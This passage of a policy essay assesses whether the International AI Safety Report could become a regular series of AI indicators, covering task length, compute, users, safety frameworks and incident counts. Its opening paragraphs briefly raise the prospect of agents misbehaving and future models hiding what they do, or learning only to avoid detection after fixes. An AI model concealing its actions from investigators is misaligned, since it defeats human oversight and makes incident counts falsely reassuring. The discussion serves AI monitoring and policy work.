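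Near misses are more informative because they can happen often enough to study and do limited damage. Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called it "a major warning shot" on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and said it might be the last one. She could be right, because if future models become better at hiding what they do, investigators will find fewer incidents, just as they would if the models had become safer.

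A drop in recorded incidents would therefore be reassuring only if investigators were confident that they could still detect incidents. METR wants independent experts to lead or review investigations of the most serious cases, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. This access would help them find out why an agent misbehaved and whether a developer's changes had removed the cause or only taught the model to avoid detection.

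## Whether the report can serve as a standing series of indicators

A government that compares figures across editions of the International AI Safety Report needs to know that the figures measure the same thing. If the definition, source or date has changed, the difference between two values may have little to do with changes in AI.

Bengio and colleagues don't present the International AI Safety Report as a running series. In the 2026 edition, they write that reviews of AI capabilities, including their own, are "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field". They list the lack of a single, continuously updated synthesis as an evidence gap, and Bengio listed nearly the same gap in 2025. They also think it is important to monitor "concrete indicators", such as the rate of algorithmic innovation and performance on real-world tasks, but they don't define any.

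### Seven tests

A standing indicator series is a set of indicators that somebody publishes at regular intervals with stable definitions, so that readers can compare values over time. It should pass seven tests:

1. Definitions stay fixed, or the publisher shows what a change did to the values.
2. Dates are regular, so readers know when to expect the next value.
3. The source is stable, with the same body using the same method each time.
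4. The publisher lists revisions to old values and explains them.
5. Every value comes with a statement of its uncertainty.
6. Values appear soon enough to affect decisions.
7. Somebody has a duty to publish the next value, and the money to do it.

The report does not fully pass any of them, which is no criticism of it as a synthesis.

Changes in the report's scope alone make fixed definitions difficult. The 2025 edition has 13 sections on individual risks and the 2026 edition has eight. The team dropped the sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the global divide in AI research, and added one on human autonomy. It narrowed the scope after extensive consultation. This sensibly divides the work with other assessments, but it ends several lines of evidence after one full edition. In 2025, for example, Bengio reported new evidence of subtler forms of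 bias in AI systems, but the 2026 edition has no section on bias where readers could check whether that evidence had grown.

Some of the dropped material appears elsewhere in a form that is hard to compare. The 2025 edition projected that the largest training runs of 2030 would need 1 to 5 gigawatts of power. The 2026 edition gives 4 to 16 gigawatts in a technical supplement, without explaining the increase. Both editions also project that AI computation will use about as much electricity as Austria or Finland "by 2026". The second edition came out in February 2026, when a standing series would have started to replace that projection with measurements.

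Full editions have appeared about a year apart, but the Key Updates follow no timetable. The first came 259 days after the 2025 edition, and the second came 41 days later. No further update had appeared by early December 2026, ten months after the second edition. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in *First Key Update* that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", and by that reasoning ten months is too long. The two updates also covered different themes, so the second gave no new values for the main trends in the first.

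The sources behind the figures change too. SWE-bench is a collection of real programming problems, and researchers often test AI on a carefully checked subset of it. The 2025 edition gives the top system's score on a high-quality subset as 45% in August 2024, while the First Key Update gives the best models' score as about 40% in late 2024. Although AI did not get worse at programming between these dates, the later score is lower, most likely because the earlier one is for agents with extra software built around a model, while Epoch AI, the source of the later one, tests models in a more standard way.

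Turnover among the writers makes such breaks easier to miss. Of the 28 people in the writing group for the 2025 edition, 13 wrote for the 2026 edition, whose two lead writers were both new to that role. New writers help a synthesis by bringing new expertise, and they have no old judgements to defend. But with this much turnover, a series of indicators can stay comparable across editions only if somebody writes the definitions down.

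The report handles revisions even worse. The First Key Update made the mistaken claim that a single AI system found 77% of the planted flaws in DARPA's competition, and the 2026 edition repeated it four months later. That edition has "Updates" headings but no list of corrected figures. Publishing one would give somebody a reason to check old numbers before reprinting them.

The mandate is also insecure, and the secretariat still has no permanent host. Bengio wrote in 2025 that the scope of any future reports was "not yet decided". In a foreword to the 2026 edition, the British minister Kanishka Narayan promises support for international partnerships and scientific collaboration but does not commit the government to a third edition.

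### What a late reading costs

The 2025 edition came out 55 days after its deadline for evidence, and the 2026 edition about nine weeks after its own. These are short delays for a document of this size, but AI can change noticeably in two months.

When OpenAI announced o3 during the first of these gaps, Bengio put a chart of the results in his late note and added markers to the key findings and executive summary directing readers to the note. This was an honest remedy, but it could not update the experts' risk assessments, and it depended on the Chair noticing something important just before publication.

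If a quantity doubles every *d* months, a reading that is *a* months old is too low by a factor of 2^(*a*/*d*). The table applies this formula to task length, using the seven-month doubling time in the 2026 edition and the 3.6 months reported in November 2026.

| Age of the reading | Too low by, if doubling takes 7 months | Too low by, if doubling takes 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months (a yearly edition on publication) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
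| 14 months (the same edition a year later) | 4 times | 15 times |
| 1 month (a quarterly table on publication) | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 months (the same table a quarter later) | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |

Most of the error comes from the long wait between editions, and the two months of editing add little. Publishing a few numbers every quarter would therefore help much more than finishing the full report faster.

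### What "likely" means

The 2026 edition gives ranges for some quantities, such as the two- to sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, and single figures for others. Judgements in words are harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues write that general-purpose AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", but their introduction does not define "likely", so one reader may take it to mean 55% and another 90%.

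The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, assigns probability ranges to such words. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "virtually certain" at least 99% and "unlikely" at most 33%. IPCC authors also state their confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree.

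Separating likelihood from confidence would be particularly useful for AI. The evidence on loss of control is limited and experts disagree sharply, so an IPCC author would have low confidence in any estimate of its probability. A hurried reader could mistake low confidence for low probability. For fraud with cloned voices, the same author could be highly confident that it happens but have low confidence in any estimate of how often.

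The First Key Update contains one calibrated forecast. Bengio and colleagues report that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI will "almost certainly" make cyber offence more effective by 2027, and they explain that the phrase means 95–100% confidence. The scale is the Centre's, and they did not adopt one of their own.

Defining a scale doesn't ensure that readers interpret its terms correctly. In 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that people who read sentences from IPCC reports gave "very likely" a much lower probability than the IPCC intended, even with the definitions in front of them. Their estimates were closer to the intended meaning when the sentence included the numbers. The AI report could also include the numbers, for instance as "likely (66–100%)".

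### Five quantities across two years

The table tracks five quantities across the two full editions and the Key Updates. The entries on frameworks and incidents for the 2025 edition refer to its key findings and executive summary.

| Quantity | January 2025 edition | Key Updates, late 2025 | February 2026 edition | Can readers compare the values? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | None (agents compared with people who had 30 minutes) | From 18 minutes to over 2 hours, at 50% success | About 30 minutes at 80% success, 2 to 2.5 hours at 50% | Yes, from October 2025, but only at 50% |
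| Growth in training compute | About 4 times a year | No growth rate | About 5 times a year | Only roughly, because the set of models may differ |
| Weekly users | None (ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months) | None | At least 700 million | No, there is only one value |
| Safety frameworks | No count | At least 12 companies have one | 12 companies published or updated one in 2025 | No, the definition changed |
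| Incidents | No count | None | A chart of monthly events involving AI-generated content | No, though the chart has its own history |

Task length is the best of the five, but the way it is presented can mislead readers. The headline figure was over two hours in October 2025, at a 50% success rate, and about half an hour in February 2026, at an 80% success rate. A reader who missed the change in success rate would conclude that AI agents had become much worse. The success rate also affects how fast progress looks. According to the October update, the 50% figure had grown more than sixfold in a year, from 18 minutes to over two hours. In the 2026 edition, the 80% figure had grown a little over threefold, from under ten minutes to about 30. This difference is too large to ignore, though rounding may explain some of it.

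The reported growth rate of training compute rose from fourfold a year in the 2025 edition to fivefold in the 2026 edition. Over five years, those rates would produce a 1,024-fold and a 3,125-fold increase. Developers may have scaled up compute faster, but the two editions also describe the models differently. The 2025 edition gave the fourfold rate for notable models since 2010 and used it for cutting-edge models too, while the 2026 edition gives the fivefold rate for the most compute-intensive models.

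The 2025 and 2026 editions both project 10,000-fold growth by 2030. This projection fits the old growth rate much better than the new one, so it was probably carried over from the 2025 edition.

### Users

The 2026 edition's figure of at least 700 million weekly users was already out of date when the edition came out. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) collects figures for ChatGPT alone: 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025. The edition's figure is correct as a minimum, but it covers all leading systems, and ChatGPT alone had already passed it.

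The edition's introduction gives a different number, "almost a billion" people who use AI in their daily lives. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) cites an estimate that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used generative AI by early 2026. That would be about 940 million of the roughly 5.3 billion people of working age. The edition's two figures may therefore both be right, with one covering weekly users and the other anybody who uses AI.

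The wording of a survey question can reverse the apparent trend in AI use. A 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC found that 58% of people in Britain had used a large language model, but only 35% did so at least weekly. A year earlier, a different survey had found that 40% had ever used one. Comparing 40% with 58% suggests fast growth, while comparing 40% with 35% suggests a decline.

The report's figures for programmers have the same problem, but here a reader can fix it using numbers in the report. The 2025 edition cites a survey by the website Stack Overflow in which 63% of professional developers used AI tools in 2024, up from 44% the year before. The headline figure in the First Key Update is for daily use, which was 51% in 2025. The chart beside it also shows that 4.6% did not use AI yet but planned to, and 14.7% did not use it and had no plans to. The other 81% or so used it at least occasionally,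 so the share using AI at all rose from 44% in 2023 to 63% in 2024 and about 81% in 2025.

User numbers would also make incident counts more informative. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimates that weekly American users of conversational AI rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to about 243 million in December 2025. If the number of harmful conversations had grown fivefold over that period, the rate per user would have fallen by about 30%. The user estimate is rough, because it scales up ChatGPT's numbers using its share of web traffic and double-counts people who use two chatbots.

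### Frameworks and incidents

The Second Key Update has a footnote naming all 12 companies in its count of safety frameworks, so anyone can check the list and add to it. Most of the report's figures lack such a list. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) gives an earlier count of four companies that had published a framework by September 2024: Anthropic in September 2023, OpenAI that December, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Magic in July. All four are on the later list, so a reader can build a small series that rises from one to two to four to at least 12. The series should count only published frameworks, because the Second Key Update in one place includes companies that had only announced one.

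Having more frameworks does not mean better protection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria covering how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk, and the scores were low. The researchers acknowledge that this may be natural in such a young field, but they found commitments so vague that it is hard to predict what a company will do or to tell whether it has kept its word. Grading the frameworks every year against the same criteria would be far more informative than counting them. Malcolm Murray, one of the researchers, led a chapter of the 2026 edition, so the report's team knows the method well.

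Incident counts are the least ready to serve as a series. The 2026 edition's chart covers only events involving AI-generated content, and it relies on a monitor whose method has changed. Switching to another database would not easily fix this, because databases count different things. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), on 5 May 2024 the AIAAIC database, which accepts "incidents and controversies", held 905 entries, while the AI Incident Database, which records real harms and near misses, held 657. A report that moved from the AI Incident Database to AIAAIC that day would have shown a 38% increase from the switch alone.

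### One indicator, written out in full

A proper entry for task length might look like this. The choices in it are suggestions, and the value comes from METR's published estimates.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Task length of the best publicly released AI agent |
| Definition | The time a skilled person needs for tasks on which the agent has a 50% chance of success |
| Source | METR, with the version number of its task set |
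| Success rate | 50%, with the 80% value beside it and never in its place |
| Reading date | The last day of each quarter, counting only models already released and measured |
| Value for 30 September 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes (GPT-5), later revised to about 3 hours 30 minutes |
| Uncertainty | METR's 95% confidence interval |
| Revision rule | When the task set changes, print METR's new estimates for all the models it has tested again, and keep the old values visible |
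| Value that prompts a review | More than 1.5 times the value that the existing trend predicts, or any value above 16 hours |

The rule about release dates avoids a problem in the Chair's late note, where a chart places o3 at the date OpenAI announced it and every other model at its release date. This makes progress look slightly faster. Some of the newer models also had better supporting software and more computing power per question. An entry should record such differences, because they can raise a score without any change in the underlying model.

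The revised value for GPT-5 shows why the revision rule has to cover whole series. METR's new tasks raised its estimate for GPT-5 but lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4, so a single conversion factor between the old and new series would be badly wrong for at least one end. A statistical office can use such a factor when it replaces the basket of goods behind a price index, because it can measure both baskets for one period and take the ratio. For METR's series, the only safe course is to replace the old values model by model.

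The review values can be tested against later estimates. Doubling every seven months from three and a half hours at the end of September 2025 gives about 6.4 hours by the end of March 2026. By then METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, nearly twice as much. The entry would have triggered a review almost eight months before METR published its update in November.

METR's confidence interval for that model was wide enough that the old trend was still barely possible, so the value should prompt a review by experts, not automatically trigger a policy. METR's measurements become unreliable above 16 hours, so passing that limit would instead be a sign that the indicator needs new tasks.

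### How climate scientists fill the gap between assessments

Full IPCC assessments appear only every five to seven years. Since 2023, a group led by Piers Forster of the University of Leeds has published *Indicators of Global Climate Change*, a yearly paper that updates the most important figures with methods as close as possible to those of the last assessment. Its estimate of human-caused warming was 1.26°C for 2022, 1.31°C for 2023 and 1.36°C for 2024. The paper is not an IPCC product, and the IPCC may reach different conclusions in its next assessment.

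The group also separates real changes from revisions to its estimates. One of its indicators is the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit while keeping an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The estimate fell from 200 billion tonnes at the start of 2024 to 130 billion at the start of 2025. People emitted only about 40 billion tonnes in between, so roughly 30 billion of the fall came from new data and methods. Without that explanation, a reader might think that emissions had nearly doubled. Readers could misread METR's re-estimate of GPT-5 in the same way.

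An AI series would need new tests far more often than a climate series needs new thermometers, because AI can outgrow a test in two years, as it has almost done with FrontierMath. Some test questions would also have to stay secret, because AI developers can train their models on any measure a government tracks. Climate scientists do not have this problem, since the physical system they measure does not respond to published results.

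Even so, the division of labour would suit AI well. One group can keep a short list of numbers up to date while another spends a year interpreting them.

### Who could keep the numbers

Several organisations already collect data that such a list would need. Epoch AI is the quickest, updating its data on computing power, costs and test scores as new models appear, and anyone can download the results. But it is a non-profit without an official mandate, and some have questioned its independence. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create its FrontierMath benchmark and had access to many of the problems and solutions. This arrangement became public only around the time OpenAI announced o3's score in December 2024.

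The Stanford AI Index, a yearly collection of data on AI from Stanford University, has appeared since 2017, so it has a better record of regular publication than the International AI Safety Report. One of its best-known figures shows why regular publication is not enough. Bengio and colleagues reproduce its estimate that 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China. A model is "notable" if it meets any one of five criteria, such as more than 1,000 citations, more than a million monthly users or a training cost above $1 million. Citations take time to accumulate, so some models from 2024 will qualify only later. As training costs rise, the $1 million threshold also becomes easier to pass. The count can therefore grow even if developers build no more important models than before. (The shares in the 2026 edition, including 12.3% for the rest of the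 world, add up to 101%.)

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, first published in June 2025, take a slower approach, rating AI from one to five on nine human abilities, including language, problem-solving and social interaction. Because each level describes what AI can do, the scale remains useful after models have mastered a particular test. But the scale is coarse, so AI could improve a great deal without moving up a level. The ratings would therefore be more useful for explaining a trend than for giving early warning of it.

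The UK AI Security Institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, based on its own tests of more than 30 models. The institute can test some models before release, which few outsiders can do, and it already provides part of the International AI Safety Report's secretariat. It would be the easiest partner for an annex. But the institute belongs to one government, which could change its priorities or cut its budget.

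The UN's scientific panel has the strongest mandate. The General Assembly created it in 2025 and asked it for a report every year, and the panel produced a preliminary one in 2026. However, its subject is much broader than emerging risks, and its mandate does not specify any measurements.

None of these bodies passes all seven tests alone. A workable arrangement would be for specialists such as METR, Epoch AI and the UK institute to do the measuring, and for the International AI Safety Report's secretariat to publish a short table of their data every quarter. The UN panel could refer to the same table, so governments would not have to reconcile two sets of numbers. This would also fit the report's founding rule against producing new material, since the secretariat would only compile existing results.

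### The case against a dashboard

Many experts would resist turning the report's synthesis into a set of indicators, with good reason. Much of the report's value lies in judgement. The chart of AI incidents misleads anyone who does not know that it follows news coverage, and readers can infer little about novices from a model's score on a virology test until somebody explains the laboratory trial. Numbers also draw attention to whatever is easy to measure. Nobody counts how many AI agents have access to critical systems, so the indicators would omit that risk even if it were growing faster than the others.

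Combining many results into one score makes this worse, because the score depends on how they are combined. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, built a public dashboard from 19 benchmarks, sorted into the four kinds of systemic risk in the EU's code of practice. They tested 18 models, varying the wording of harmful requests and simulating real use. Scores fell by 14 to 37 points when they counted each model's worst results instead of its average, so an average can hide weaknesses that an attacker would look for.

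Their dashboard also shows how to reduce this problem. Users can switch between average and worst-case scores, change how much a model's capability affects its rating, and trace each rating back to the tests behind it. In a survey of 21 people, most found the scores easy to understand and said the dashboard encouraged them to look at results under different settings. The sample was very small, though, and people who find a score easy to understand may still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

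A fixed annex alongside the report would avoid most of these problems. It could give each quantity its own row, with no overall score, and refer readers to the passage where the experts weigh the evidence. It could also keep empty rows for things nobody measures yet. Readers would be less likely to overlook an empty row that reappears every quarter than a sentence in a list of evidence gaps.

The annex could also help the team decide when to write a Key Update. There is currently no published rule for when one will appear or what it will cover. If a reading passed its review value, the writers would have to explain within, say, two months whether the change was real and which of their judgements it affected. They would still make no policy recommendation, because this requirement would apply only to them.

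Some readers would look only at the annex and ignore the text. Many already read only the executive summary, where the mistaken 77% figure appeared without the details that would have let them question it. A table with a source, a date and a list of corrections would probably mislead fewer readers.

The annex could start with task length and training compute, which already have specialist sources, and the list of companies with frameworks, which needs only a fixed rule for which companies to include. A measure of weekly use would need the same survey question asked in several countries. Incident counts should wait until somebody can estimate how many incidents the press misses, because putting precise-looking counts in an official table would make them seem more reliable than they are.
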